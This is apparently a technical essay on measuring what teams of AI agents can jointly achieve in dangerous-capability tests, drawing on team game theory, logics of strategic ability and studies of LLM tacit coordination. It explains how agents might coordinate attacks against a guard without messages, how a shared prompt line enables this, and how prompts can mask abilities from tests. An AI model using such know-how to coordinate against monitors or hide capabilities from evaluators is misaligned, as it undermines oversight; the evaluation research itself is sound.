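Von Neumann's theorem fails for teams whose members choose independently. In the two-door game, two such agents can guarantee a success probability of only 1/4. But if the guard has to settle on a mixed strategy first, without knowing theirs, one of the doors will be unwatched at least half the time, and the agents succeed with probability at least 1/2 if they both go there. Where the result falls between 1/4 and 1/2 depends on which side can predict the other.

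In *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, Schulman and Vazirani (2019) calculated how large this difference can get when both sides are teams without a shared random signal. If payoffs range from −1 to 1 and each team has k members with two actions each, the largest possible difference is 2(1 − 2¹⁻ᵏ). For teams of two, that is half the range of payoffs. For teams of ten, it is nearly the whole range, so in some games the team that commits to its strategy last wins almost every time.

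A tester therefore has to choose the simulated defender with care. If the guard is a script that tosses a coin, two agents who always go left will score 50%, and so will two agents with a secret signal. If the guard instead learns from earlier runs and watches the door the team has used most, the first pair drops to zero and the second stays at 50%. Only the second pair has the ability to succeed half the time whatever the guard does. (How many runs it takes to tell such scores apart is a statistical question, which comes later.)

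### How much a team loses without a shared signal

Basilico and colleagues divide the value a team can guarantee with a shared signal by the value it can guarantee without one, and call this ratio the price of uncorrelation. In the two-door game, the ratio is 2 for two agents and 512 for ten. They prove that for a team of k members with m actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, the ratio is at most mᵏ⁻¹, and the two-door game reaches this limit.

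Their proof shows how a team could manage without the signal. The team starts from the best plan that uses one. The first member chooses each action as often as it would under that plan, and every other member chooses evenly among the actions it would ever take under the plan. If the plan used some combination of actions with probability P, the first member plays its part with probability at least P, and each of the other k − 1 members plays its part with probability at least 1/m. The combination therefore comes up with probability at least P/mᵏ⁻¹. Schulman and Vazirani show that there is no such guarantee if every member keeps its own frequencies from the original plan.

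The average loss is far smaller than the worst case. Basilico and colleagues generated 100 random games for each combination of team size and number of actions. With two team members and many actions, the ratio settled at about 1.15, although it could have been over 100. Celli and Gatti used random games with several moves to compare teams that could talk during play with teams that could only agree on a plan beforehand. In games with about 2,000 possible endings, the ratio averaged below 2, although it could have exceeded 45.

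I wouldn't rely on these averages for dangerous-capability tests. When payoffs are random numbers, almost any combination of actions earns something, so a team that fails to coordinate loses little. An attack that works only if every agent does its part at the same time is much closer to the two-door game. The random games may be a better guide to attacks that allow partial progress. Even among generated games, Basilico and colleagues found an exception in a class that models firms competing on price, where a shared signal seemed to matter more as the number of actions grew.

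### Calculating the guarantee

How hard it is to calculate v for a realistic game, instead of estimating it from test runs, depends on what the team can share. Celli and Gatti show that if members can talk privately throughout the game, a tester can treat them as a single player, and the time needed to calculate v grows only moderately with the size of the game.

If team members can agree on a plan only beforehand, the problem is much harder, because the number of possible joint plans grows exponentially. The best strategy needs only a few of these plans, at most as many as the opponent has move sequences, but finding the right ones is difficult. In *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies*, Farina, Celli and colleagues (2020) developed a method for teams of two that was about a thousand times faster than the best earlier one. Carminati and colleagues' 2026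 method works especially well when team members know nearly the same things, and slows down as their private information diverges.

These methods also assume that all members want the same outcome. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025) notes that this assumption makes it possible to treat a team with a shared signal as one player.

When teammates choose independently, even finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium is hard. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding one with two players on each side is as hard as in games where the players' interests have no special structure. An efficient method for either problem would give an efficient method for the other, and most computer scientists doubt that either exists. The result helps explain why some natural learning algorithms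 never converge in these team games. Finding the best equilibrium for a team against a single opponent is also hard.

The value that assumes the most communication is the easiest to calculate, and also the highest. A tester who uses it because the others are too hard to calculate will overestimate how well a team can do when its members can't communicate that freely.

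## Hidden information: having a winning plan and knowing it

In the third variant of the two-door game, the guard is already watching one of the doors, and agent a can see which one but agent b cannot. Going through the unwatched door together would always work, but b cannot carry out its part of this plan because it doesn't know which door is unwatched.

### Strategies an agent can follow

Logics of ability under imperfect information therefore allow only uniform strategies. Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici, in *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities*, define these for agents that remember everything they have observed. Let h and h′ be two sequences of states that the game might have passed through. They look the same to an agent if they have the same length and, at every position, the agent can't tell the state in h from the state in h′. A strategy s is uniform if s(h) = s(h′) whenever h and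 h′ look the same to the agent. In a joint strategy, each member's part must be uniform for that member.

Whether a strategy counts as uniform depends on what the agent remembers. In a simple shell game, a shuffler puts a ball under one of two shells while a guesser watches, then closes the shells, and the guesser picks one. A guesser with memory can follow the rule "pick the shell where the ball went". A memoryless guesser, which acts only on what it sees now, has to pick the same shell in both cases because the closed shells look alike. If a harness clears an AI agent's context between watching and picking, the agent becomes a memoryless guesser, even though the model hasn't changed.

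The definition also assumes that an agent has the same actions available in states it can't tell apart, since it could otherwise use the list of actions to distinguish them. Testers can easily break this assumption by accident. If b's list of tools changes with the guard's position, b has information that the tester thinks it lacks.

### When only one agent sees the guard

Let b go left with probability y. Since b can't see the guard, y is the same wherever the guard stands. Agent a's best choice is the unwatched door. The team then succeeds with probability y if the left door is unwatched and 1 − y if the right door is. These add up to 1, so the smaller is at most 1/2, and the team gets 1/2 in both cases if b tosses a fair coin. The guaranteed success probability is therefore 1/2. A single agent with both agents' information would always succeed, so the pooled-information score is 1.

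It still helps that a can see the guard. When neither agent can see it and they choose independently, they can guarantee only a 1/4 chance of winning. A shared random signal would help them in that case, but it adds nothing when a can see the guard. Even with the signal, b must pick its door without knowing where the guard is, so the two probabilities still add up to at most 1.

Now suppose a sends b a message that says which door is unwatched, and the message arrives with probability r wherever the guard stands. If it arrives, both agents take that door. If it doesn't, b tosses a coin. The team succeeds with probability

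r + (1 − r)/2 = (1 + r)/2.

With a channel that delivers 80% of messages, the team succeeds 90% of the time. It can't guarantee more, because b faces the same game as before whenever it receives nothing. Agent a doesn't need to know whether the message arrived, since the unwatched door is its best choice either way. If the defender can block the channel, the delivery rate r is 0 in the worst case and the team's success rate falls to 1/2.

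### Lucky guesses that count as ability

Bulling and colleagues distinguish four things people might mean when they say a team can do something. The table applies them to the game without messages, with the guard on the right.

| Sense of "able" | What it requires | Does the pair have it? |
|---|---|---|
| A plan on paper | Some joint plan works, even if the members lack the information to follow it | Yes |
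| Objective ability | Some uniform joint strategy works from the actual state | Yes |
| Knowing that a strategy exists | The team knows that some uniform joint strategy works, but perhaps not which | Yes |
| Subjective ability | One uniform joint strategy works from every state the team considers possible | No |

The pair has the objective ability because the guard is on the right, so the strategy "both go left" works. This strategy is uniform because it doesn't depend on where the guard is. If the guard were on the left, "both go right" would work. So the pair has the objective ability to succeed wherever the guard stands, although it can guarantee success only half the time.

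Objective ability is a weak condition. For example, anyone with a keyboard has the objective ability to log in to any account at the first attempt, because some string is the password and typing that particular string is a uniform strategy. Subjective ability requires a single string that works for every password the person considers possible, so only people who know the password have it.

In *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information*, Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski consider the subjective reading more relevant to solving games. A bridge or poker player needs a strategy that wins against every hand the opponents might hold. The objective reading reflects the view of an outsider who can see all the hands. Bulling and colleagues think it captures something important about machines, and it makes sense when a designer knows the conditions in advance and can install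 the right program.

In a safety test, the person who writes the prompt can easily become that outsider. If testers try many prompts against a guard who always stands on the right, they will find that "go left" scores 100%, and they may attribute the score to good elicitation. They can avoid this mistake by fixing the prompt before choosing the guard's position at random.

The formula for guaranteed success probability already follows the subjective reading, because it fixes the team's strategy before taking the worst case over hidden states. Kurpiewski's doctoral thesis, *E-voting, Card Games, and Drone Teams* (2025), describes a similar way to turn a subjective question into an objective one, by adding an opening move in which the environment picks any state the team considers possible.

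### Knowing that a plan exists

In *Intelligence in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Yuan (2019) use an example based on the Battle of the Atlantic to show the difference between knowing that a winning strategy exists and knowing which one it is. A British convoy and a German U-boat each choose one of three routes. Russian mines block one route, but neither side knows which. Suppose the British have decoded German messages and know where the U-boat will go. At most two routes are dangerous, so the British know that at least one is safe, but they don't know which. If the U-boat takes route 2, they have to choose between routes 1 and 3, and the mines may be on either. Tossing a coin guarantees them only a one-in-two chance of safe passage.

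If the Russians join the coalition, it gains the ability to save the convoy, because they know where the mines are. None of their moves affect the outcome, so they contribute only information. Similarly, an agent that can only read files may be what makes an AI team dangerous, and a tester who counts only the agents that can act would miss it. A team may also know that a plan exists but lack a single fact it needs to use it. An attacker who obtained a leaked map of a network might suddenly gain an ability without any change to the model.

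An agent can sometimes work out the missing fact by remembering its own actions. *Strategic Coalitions with Perfect Recall* (Naumov and Tao, 2017) describes a system in which an agent has to give instruction 0 in one state and instruction 1 in another, but can't tell the two states apart. If it starts in either state, it knows that one of the instructions works but not which. If it starts a step earlier, it can give an instruction that always leads to the first state. Because it remembers doing so, it knows to give instruction 0 next. A test that begins halfway through a task, with no record of the earlier steps, may therefore miss an ability that the agent would have had from the beginning.

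### Three ways a group can know something

Subjective ability refers to the states that "the team" considers possible, which is ambiguous when members know different things. There are three common ways to define what a group knows:

- Distributed knowledge is whatever follows from all that the members know between them.
- Mutual knowledge is what every member knows.
- Common knowledge is what every member knows, and knows that every member knows, and so on without end.

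Each definition requires the team's strategy to cover a different set of states. Under distributed knowledge, the strategy must cover only the states that no member can rule out. Under mutual knowledge, it must cover every state that at least one member considers possible. Common knowledge adds the states that some member would consider possible in one of those states, then repeats this step with the added states until there are no more to add.

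This matters in the two-door game with an unreliable message. The guard is on the right, and agent a has sent its message but doesn't know whether agent b received it.

| What the team has to know | Able if the message arrived? | Able if it was lost? |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed knowledge | Yes | Yes |
| Mutual knowledge | Yes | No |
| Common knowledge | No | No |

Suppose the message arrived. With distributed knowledge, the strategy has to work only in the actual state, and "both go left" does. With mutual knowledge, it also has to work in the state where the message was lost, because agent a considers that possible. "Both go left, even if b hears nothing" works in both states. With common knowledge, the strategy also has to work if the guard is on the left, because b would have considered that possible if it had heard nothing. No strategy can do this, because when b hears nothing, it would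 have to go left for one position of the guard and right for the other.

If the message was lost, both positions of the guard are already on the list under mutual knowledge, so the team lacks the ability. Under distributed knowledge, the team still has the ability because agent a knows where the guard is, even though agent b would actually have to guess.

Mutual knowledge gives the most sensible results in this game. If both agents have learned where the guard is, they will take the unwatched door even if agent a isn't sure that agent b got the message, so requiring common knowledge is too strict. Bulling and colleagues note that mutual knowledge is the usual choice in the literature, but call it somewhat arbitrary.

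With distributed knowledge, a team can count as knowing how to do something that no member knows how to do. In another of Naumov and Tao's examples, three agents vote and the majority decides what happens next. Two of them want the same outcome and could force it, but neither knows which way to vote. Each can rule out the possibility that confuses the other, so together they have enough information to work out the right vote, and Naumov and Tao count them as knowing how to win.

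### When a new member removes an ability

Jiang, Zhang and Perrussel (2015), in *Knowledge Sharing in Coalitions*, object to definitions based on mutual or common knowledge. They use a shell game with two guessers. In one version, only the first guesser sees where the ball goes, and only the second can pick a shell. Neither can win alone, and on the standard definitions they can't win together either, even though the first guesser could simply tell the second where the ball is.

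In the other version, the first guesser sees the ball and picks the shell, while the second does nothing. The first guesser can win alone. Jiang and colleagues argue that under most existing definitions the pair cannot win, because the second guesser doesn't know where the ball is. That result would break the rule that a team can't lose an ability by gaining a member.

The ability disappears if every member's strategy has to ignore any difference that at least one member can't see. But under Bulling and colleagues' definition, a strategy has to be uniform only for the agent that follows it, so the first guesser can still pick the right shell and the pair wins.

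The problem returns even under their definition if the game changes slightly. Suppose the shuffler could have hidden the ball up a sleeve. The first guesser saw it go under the left shell and can still win alone. But the second guesser thinks it might be up the sleeve, in which case picking either shell would lose. With mutual knowledge, the pair's strategy has to win in that state too, so the pair can't guarantee a win even though the first guesser can.

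Jiang and colleagues solve this by assuming that members share everything they know before they act. Each member's strategy then has to be uniform only across states that the team together can't tell apart. A new member can rule out some of the states a strategy must cover but never add any, so the team never loses an ability by growing. Jiang and colleagues prove that the two laws of joint ability, about weaker goals and about combining separate teams, also hold under this definition.

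But this solution effectively turns the team into one agent. In the two-door game without messages, it gives a success probability of 1, whereas the real pair can guarantee only 1/2. Treating the team as one agent is reasonable if the agents write everything they find into one shared file and read it before each move, but much less reasonable if they have to decide what to pass on. In experiments, AI agents often fail to share facts that their teammates need.

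### What a program can work out

Working backwards from the goal quickly shows what a team can guarantee, but only if every agent sees the full state. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) proves that when information is hidden and team members have perfect memory, no program can correctly determine for every game what the team can guarantee. The proof turns any computer program into a game in which the team can guarantee its goal exactly when that program runs forever. A method that solved all such games would therefore also determine which programs never stop, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 to be impossible.

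The result concerns games with no length limit. A test that ends after a fixed number of moves has finitely many strategies, so a program could in principle try them all, but there are usually too many to try in practice. An agent that chooses between two actions in each of 30 situations it can tell apart has about a billion strategies, and two such agents have about a billion billion joint strategies.

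Some restrictions on who knows what make the general problem solvable again. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) shows that it is solvable when the agents' observations form a hierarchy, in which each agent sees everything that the agents below it see. The two-door game in which only *a* sees the guard is a simple case. *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* (Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues, 2018) shows that it is also solvable when anything an outsider tells one team member reaches all the others. The paper applies this result to a fraud against identity checks, where an insider helps an attacker pass once without enabling the attacker to pass alone later.

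The problem is also solvable for memoryless agents, but it is at least as hard as NP-complete problems, for which nobody expects a fast general method. Working backwards doesn't solve it, because an agent's choice in one state also fixes its choice in every state that looks the same to it, and those states may come up in different parts of the game.

### Bounds from above and below

Jamroga and colleagues avoid the exact calculation by bounding the answer for memoryless agents from above and below. For the upper bound, they check whether the team could reach its goal if every member saw the full state. If it couldn't, the real team can't either. In the variant where the guard and the agents choose at the same moment, no plan guarantees success even with full information, so the upper bound settles the question. When only agent a can see the guard, the upper bound is inconclusive because the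 team could always succeed with full information. The upper bound is quick to compute and can rule an attack out, but it can't show that an attack is possible.

A lower bound has to guarantee that the real team has a strategy. One method is to work backwards again and, for each state, look for a move that works in every state that some member considers possible. This gives the guarantee for a single agent that also knows when it has reached the goal, but not for a team, because the moves found for different states may conflict.

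An example with four hidden states in a row shows how this can happen, and Jamroga and colleagues' counterexample has the same structure. Both agents going left succeeds in states 1, 2 and 3, and both going right succeeds in states 2, 3 and 4. Agent a can't tell 1 from 2, or 3 from 4, and agent b can't tell 2 from 3. Taken one at a time, each state has a plan that works in every state that either agent considers possible there. In state 2, for example, those are states 1, 2 and 3, so going left works. In state 3, they are states 2, 3 and 4, so going right works.

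But no single strategy works in all four states. State 1 requires both agents to go left, so a also goes left in state 2. Then b has to go left in state 2, and therefore also in state 3. That forces a to go left in state 3, and therefore also in state 4, where only going right succeeds.

The solution is to choose one plan for the whole chain, which is the list of states given by common knowledge. These lists never overlap, so their plans can't conflict. However, the lists can be very long when team members know different things, and finding a plan for a long list is hard. The method therefore works best for single agents and for teams whose members know mostly the same things. It can also fail to detect a real ability, particularly when agents forget what they have already done.

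### How large a game current tools can handle

Kurpiewski tested these bounds on the last few tricks of a bridge hand, asking whether one player, the declarer, could be sure of winning. The largest model had over 70 million states, and his program built and checked it in about 75 minutes. An established program that computes exact answers took more than two hours on a model with 346 states and reached the 48-hour limit on models with about 13,000. In the standard version of the game, the upper and lower bounds agreed in every case tested. Jamroga and colleagues had found in earlier experiments that the gap between the bounds grows with decks of more than 20 cards.

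The declarer controls two hands of cards but is still a single agent, and real teams are much harder to analyze. In a benchmark called Castles, workers from two castles try to defeat a third. The bounds don't help there because the workers forget their earlier moves, so Kurpiewski searched directly for a winning strategy. His program took about 45 minutes with seven workers in the game and exceeded the four-hour limit with eight. The exact program ran out of time with five.

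One way to handle larger systems is to split the problem up. In *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Abilities in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems*, Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Mikulski (2025) check each agent against a simplified description of its surroundings and then combine the results. If the method finds that a team has an ability, the finding is reliable, even for teams with perfect memory. But the method needs a suitable description of each agent's surroundings, which would be hard to write for a language model acting freely in a real network.

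## Choosing the same plan without full communication

A team can have several winning joint strategies and still fail, because its members may carry out parts of different ones. In the two-door game with no guard and no messages, the agents can win by both going left or both going right, so ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩success is true. But if each agent guesses, they choose the same door only half the time.

More doors make this worse. If there are k doors and both agents choose a door uniformly at random, b picks a's door with probability 1/k, so the team succeeds less often even though it has k winning strategies instead of two. With n agents, the probability that they all choose the same door is 1/kⁿ⁻¹, so five agents guessing among ten doors would succeed on average once in 10,000 runs.

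The formula for guaranteed success probability doesn't capture the problem either. It uses the team's best joint strategy, and here "both go left" gives a value of 1, even without a shared random signal. That value is realistic only if somebody chooses the strategy and every member knows the choice.

Hawke describes two generals who are sure to win if they attack at the same time. Each knows that the other is nearby and wants the same thing, but they can't send messages and never agreed on a time. Hawke concludes that they cannot enforce victory, although they could win "as a matter of luck". Every possible time of attack gives them a winning plan, and neither general can tell which plan the other will follow.

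### A test for silent teams

Hawke introduces a new operator, ((A))φ, which means that team A can guarantee φ even if its members cannot communicate. It covers one round of a game with two players and rests on four assumptions, all of them common knowledge in the team:

- Solidarity: the agents know who is on the team, and each treats the team's goal as its own.
- Minimal rationality: an agent that has an action certain to succeed will take such an action, and no agent takes an action that is certain to fail.
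- Complete information: the agents know the rules, including the result of every combination of actions.
- Perfect information: the agents know the current state of the game.

To apply the definition to a pair, cross out every hopeless action, meaning one that fails whatever the partner does. The pair has the ability if at least one agent then has an action that succeeds with everything the partner has left. (Some combination has to succeed in the first place.)

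Suppose the right-hand door is bricked up. Going right is hopeless for both agents, which leaves only left, so the pair can succeed without communicating. If both doors are open, neither action is hopeless. The agents succeed only if they choose the same door, so the pair lacks the ability to ensure success without communicating.

Coalition Logic cannot express this difference. Hawke proves that none of its formulas can distinguish between two games, which can be described in terms of doors. The first has one open door and one bricked-up door, and the second has two open doors and one bricked-up door. Agents who communicate can guarantee success in both games, but a pair who cannot communicate can guarantee it only in the first.

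### When the easier goal is out of reach

If both doors are open and the goal is "both go left", going right is certain to fail, so each agent can count on the other to go left, and the pair can guarantee the goal without communicating. "Both take the same door" is a weaker goal, since going left together is just one of two ways to achieve it, but the pair can't guarantee it without communicating. This breaks the law that a team able to guarantee a goal can also guarantee any weaker goal.

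The agents can't get around this just by privately aiming for the harder goal, because "both go right" would be an equally good one and they would have to choose the same goal.

The law for combining abilities also fails. Suppose one alarm rings if a goes right and b goes left, and another rings if a goes left and b goes right. Agent a can keep the first alarm silent by going left, and b can keep the second silent by going left. But a could instead silence the second by going right, and b could silence the first by going right. To keep both alarms silent, they have to take the same door, as in the original game. Either agent can silence either alarm, but neither knows which one the other will silence.

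This means that accepting more solutions can lower a team's score. Suppose a tester first asks two agents to meet in one particular folder on a server, then tells them that any of ten folders is acceptable. Agents that each pick one of the ten at random would drop from 100% to 10%. If the tester makes only the scoring more generous and leaves the agents' instructions the same, the score can't fall. A test report should therefore state the goal as the agents received it, separately from the scoring rule.

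The definition is harder to apply when an outsider, such as a guard, can interfere. In one of Hawke's examples, an outsider can spoil every combination of the two agents' actions except one. Sensible agents would choose that combination, but no action is strictly hopeless, so a simple extension of the definition counts the team as unable. Hawke suggests also crossing out any action that doesn't belong to a combination that succeeds whatever outsiders do. This gives the right answer in the example, but Hawke calls the proposal tentative and expects further difficulties in larger games.

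### Discarding the worse strategies

An earlier definition lets agents rule out more than hopeless actions. Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance (2007), in *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability*, describe a process of repeated elimination:

1. Each agent starts with all the strategies it could follow.
2. It compares them in pairs. Strategy s is at least as good as t if the agent believes that s succeeds in every case where t does, given the strategies its teammates have kept.
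3. It discards t if s is at least as good as t but t is not at least as good as s.
4. All the agents repeat the comparison with what is left, until nobody can discard anything more.
5. The team has joint ability if every combination of the surviving strategies achieves the goal.

A game with three doors shows how the rounds build on each other. The table gives the result for each pair of choices.

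| | b takes door 1 | b takes door 2 | b takes door 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a takes door 1 | success | success | failure |
| a takes door 2 | success | failure | success |
| a takes door 3 | failure | success | failure |

Door 3 works only if the partner takes door 2, while door 1 works if the partner takes either door 1 or door 2, so both agents discard door 3. Without door 3, door 2 works only with door 1, while door 1 still works with both remaining doors. Both agents therefore discard door 2 as well, take door 1 and succeed.

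Hawke's definition does not give the pair this ability, because every door works with at least one of the partner's three choices but none works with all three. Liu, Liang and Liu (2023) point out in *Epistemic JAADL* that Hawke removes only strategies that always fail. Removing more requires a stronger assumption, that the agents reason about each other's reasoning. If both stop after one round and take door 2, they fail.

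Neither definition helps in the no-guard game. Each agent does better by going the same way as its partner, whether left or right, so the agents discard neither option. Two of the four combinations, those in which the agents go different ways, therefore fail.

### A signal with two meanings

Ghaderi and his co-authors use abstract facts and actions in their examples, but these translate easily into the two-door game. Agent a sees which door the guard is watching and can either press a buzzer or stay silent. Agent b hears whether the buzzer sounded, then picks a door. Agent b can't see the guard, but it knows that agent a can.

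In their Example 2, the goal requires agent a to buzz if the guard is on the left and stay silent if the guard is on the right, and requires agent b to take the unwatched door. Because a can do its part in only one way, b can work out the guard's position from the buzzer, so the pair has joint ability.

Example 3 drops the requirement on a, so the goal is only that b takes the unwatched door. Anything that achieves the old goal also achieves this one. But now a could buzz to mean either "guard on the left" or "guard on the right". Both codes work, but b doesn't know which one a is using, and Ghaderi and colleagues prove that the pair has no joint ability.

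In their Example 4, the goal is easier still, and the team regains the ability to achieve it. In the door version, a guard on the right is asleep unless the buzzer sounds. Agent a will stay silent when the guard is on the right, because that makes success certain. So if b hears a buzz, the guard must be on the left, and b can safely go right. If b hears nothing, the guard is either on the left or asleep on the right, so going right is still safe. Although each of the three goals is easier than the one before, the team is able to achieve the first and third but not the second.

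Extra tools and knowledge can cause the same trouble. *On Joint Ability in the Presence of Sensing*, by Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance, describes two agents that take turns to open a safe with two locks in exactly four steps. An agent can check a lock's combination or press one of its buttons, and a wrong press sets off the alarm. If each agent can operate only its own lock, the two can always open the safe, even if they can't see each other's actions. Each checks its lock, then each presses the right button. If both agents can operate both locks and can't see each other's actions, success is no longer certain. One might already know both combinations and start opening the safe alone, while the other follows a different plan and ruins the attempt.

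### Focal points and prior agreement

In an example from Liu and colleagues, two robots can each push a carriage or wait. The carriage moves if exactly one robot pushes, and stays where it is if both push or both wait. Moving it from its starting position to the next requires robot 1 to push and robot 2 to wait, and each robot can work this out alone. If the goal is instead to keep the carriage in place for one more step, both can push or both can wait, and the robots can't choose between these two plans by elimination.

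Almost anybody would expect the robots to wait, since doing nothing is the obvious way to leave something where it is. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal points" for options, such as waiting here, that stand out for reasons other than their payoff. For example, if two people have to name the same number from 1 to 100, only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs match, but people often settle on 1, 50 or 100. Hawke sets focal points aside, and Ghaderi and his co-authors assume that the agents have no conventions. Their results cover only what agents can work out from the rules of the game, so real agents may do much better.

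Agreeing on a rule in advance is even simpler, since an attacker could add one line to both prompts, such as "if several doors will do, take the first one listed". A team that fails a test only because its members chose different plans is therefore not much safer than one that passes.

Without prior agreement, everything depends on whether the agents find the same option salient. If a picks door i with probability pᵢ and b picks it with probability qᵢ, they match with probability

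p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₖqₖ.

The chance that two copies with the same probabilities choose the same door is at least 1/k, where k is the number of doors, and it reaches 1 if both always choose one particular door. For two different models the chance can be zero, because one might always go left and the other always right, even though each would score 100% with a copy of itself.

### Whether language models match each other

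In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models open questions, such as naming a letter or a city. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward for either matching or differing from the answer of another participant, whom they couldn't contact. When matching was rewarded, two copies of a model gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people.

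Some of this agreement is habit, since copies of a model also matched more often than people when matching wasn't rewarded. But the models matched more often when it was rewarded, so they were also responding to the goal. Pairs of different models matched less often than copies did. Telling a model whether it faced a copy of itself or a person changed its written reasoning a lot but had little effect on the results.

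In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play single-round games with copies of themselves, without messages. They rotated the action labels so that a habit of picking the first option would not be mistaken for coordination. On their scale, 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium, roughly what players without a common plan might get, and 1 is the best joint result. In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four.

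Larger groups did much worse. In one game, two teams of two or three agents earned more if they divided themselves between the actions in similar proportions. The best score was only 0.13 with two actions, and a model that had reached it scored −0.12 with three. The researchers left the two strongest models out of this test because of the cost, and the others had at most 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the models a serious attacker would use.

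### What stands out to a model

Models don't always find the same things salient as people do. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models the multiple-choice questions from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured agreement with a coordination index, which is the probability that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer. If mⱼ of n participants choose option j, the index is

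CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

If seven of ten agents choose the left door and three choose the right, the chance that two agents picked at random chose the same door is (42 + 6)/90, or about 0.53. The researchers then multiply this by the number of options, so that random guessing scores about 1 on any question. The 7–3 split scores 1.07, so even a fairly strong preference for one door can leave agents coordinating little better than if they guessed.

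The table shows average scores when participants were trying to match. For the "local prompt", the researchers told the model that it came from the city in question and that its partner was a person from there.

| | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, plain prompt | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Amsterdam, local prompt | 1.85 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, plain prompt | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
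| Nottingham, local prompt | 2.18 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

These scores compare models within a family. When the researchers pooled models from different families, people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions.

One of those questions offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Most people trying to match chose Florida. The models tended to choose whichever option came first, although the researchers had shuffled the list. When the prompt recommended choosing an option unlike the others, the models nearly always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. More reasoning did not reliably help. One model wrote longer and longer justifications but still chose the first option.

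A reasoning trace in *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety tests based on game theory, shows the same habit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to choose between "Alpha" and "Beta" and chose Alpha because it came first, both in the alphabet and in the description. This works if both agents read the same text. Testers can measure how much a team relies on it by shuffling the options separately for each agent. If the score falls to chance (1/k for k options), the agents were matching positions in a list. Matching positions still counts as an ability in settings where both agents would see the same list and nobody is trying to predict them, but it would fail if the format changed.

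### When the agents have different parts to play

Many joint plans require agents to do different things, which is harder when the agents are similar. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, copies of the same agent gave the same answer 27% of the time even when they were rewarded for giving different ones, compared with 4% for people.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, calculate how well copies can do at this. If N agents choose independently among K targets with the same probabilities, the chance that they all pick different ones is at most

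(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K).

Two copies of an agent that choose between two doors with identical probabilities can match every time by always going left, but they can choose different doors at most half the time. Calling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" doesn't solve this by itself, because the labels don't determine which agent should take what. In a test where two agents had to collect different balls, neither the labelled nor the unlabelled pairs completed a single episode when the researchers turned off random sampling.

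Asking agents to predict each other raised their success when they had to split up, but caused failures when they had to converge and several targets stood out equally. Yuan and colleagues instead had each agent work out from its role and the shared scene whether the task required them to converge, split up or take turns. This raised success across their collection tasks from 71.1% with prediction to 99.6%. The agents still exchanged no messages, but the researchers had given them the same method for dividing the work, which is a form of prior agreement.

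Agents can also settle conflicts by judging the same situation separately. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) reports 8,511 conflicts, nearly all over goals, among agents running on seven models. Agents on five of the models agreed on more than 90% of conflicts in the first round. Agents on the other two agreed less often, so this skill depends heavily on the model.

The Cat and Dog game closely resembles Ghaderi and colleagues' Example 3, and models do badly at it. In the version described in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), one agent, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog. She can switch a light on or off without losing points, and her partner Bob then guesses the animal. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can instead give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself,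 for a safe total of 5. Either player can also end the game for a small reward. "Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" are equally good codes, and the players haven't agreed on either.

Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on means cat" and did well when paired with a copy of itself. In a game with GPT-5.2 as Bob, the two models used opposite codes, and each described its own as the natural one in its reasoning. Pairs of different models scored well below the safe 5 points. Some models playing Alice switched the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob learned nothing from it.

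Performance got worse when the researchers then told the models that their partner was an identical copy. It should have improved if each model had a stable idea of the natural code. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, and as Alice it always switched on the light. Copies may match well on a city or a letter because both answer the same question in the same position. In Cat and Dog, one has to choose a signal and the other interpret it, and knowing that they are copies doesn't tell them which code to use.

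Newer models are not reliably better at this. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed it more often when they reasoned for longer.

Hayler and colleagues also found that models can favor different focal points in the same game. In one game, two agents had to pick the same lever. They could succeed by both choosing the lever that paid slightly more than the rest, at 1.01, or by both choosing the one with a big red arrow pointing to it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher-paying lever, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs.

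In Cat and Dog, the researchers gave every agent the same short set of principles, which told them to avoid any plan that relied on an arbitrary code or division of roles. The agents then consistently removed the wall and took the 5 points. But in games where they could have developed a code as they played, the same principles made them too cautious, and they kept choosing the safe option. Such a prompt could raise a team's score on one test and hide an ability that another test is meant to measure.

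## Estimating a guarantee from test runs

The models, prompts and harness of an AI team define a single mixed strategy, because they determine how likely each agent is to take each action after anything it might observe. Testers can't write down all these probabilities, but they can run the team many times and count its successes. They want to know the strategy's lowest chance of success across all opponents and hidden states, which is the inner part of the formula for guaranteed success probability.

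Agents can get a good score by luck because their random choices turned out well, the hidden state was easy, or the opponent was weak. Repeating the same test corrects only for the first kind of luck.
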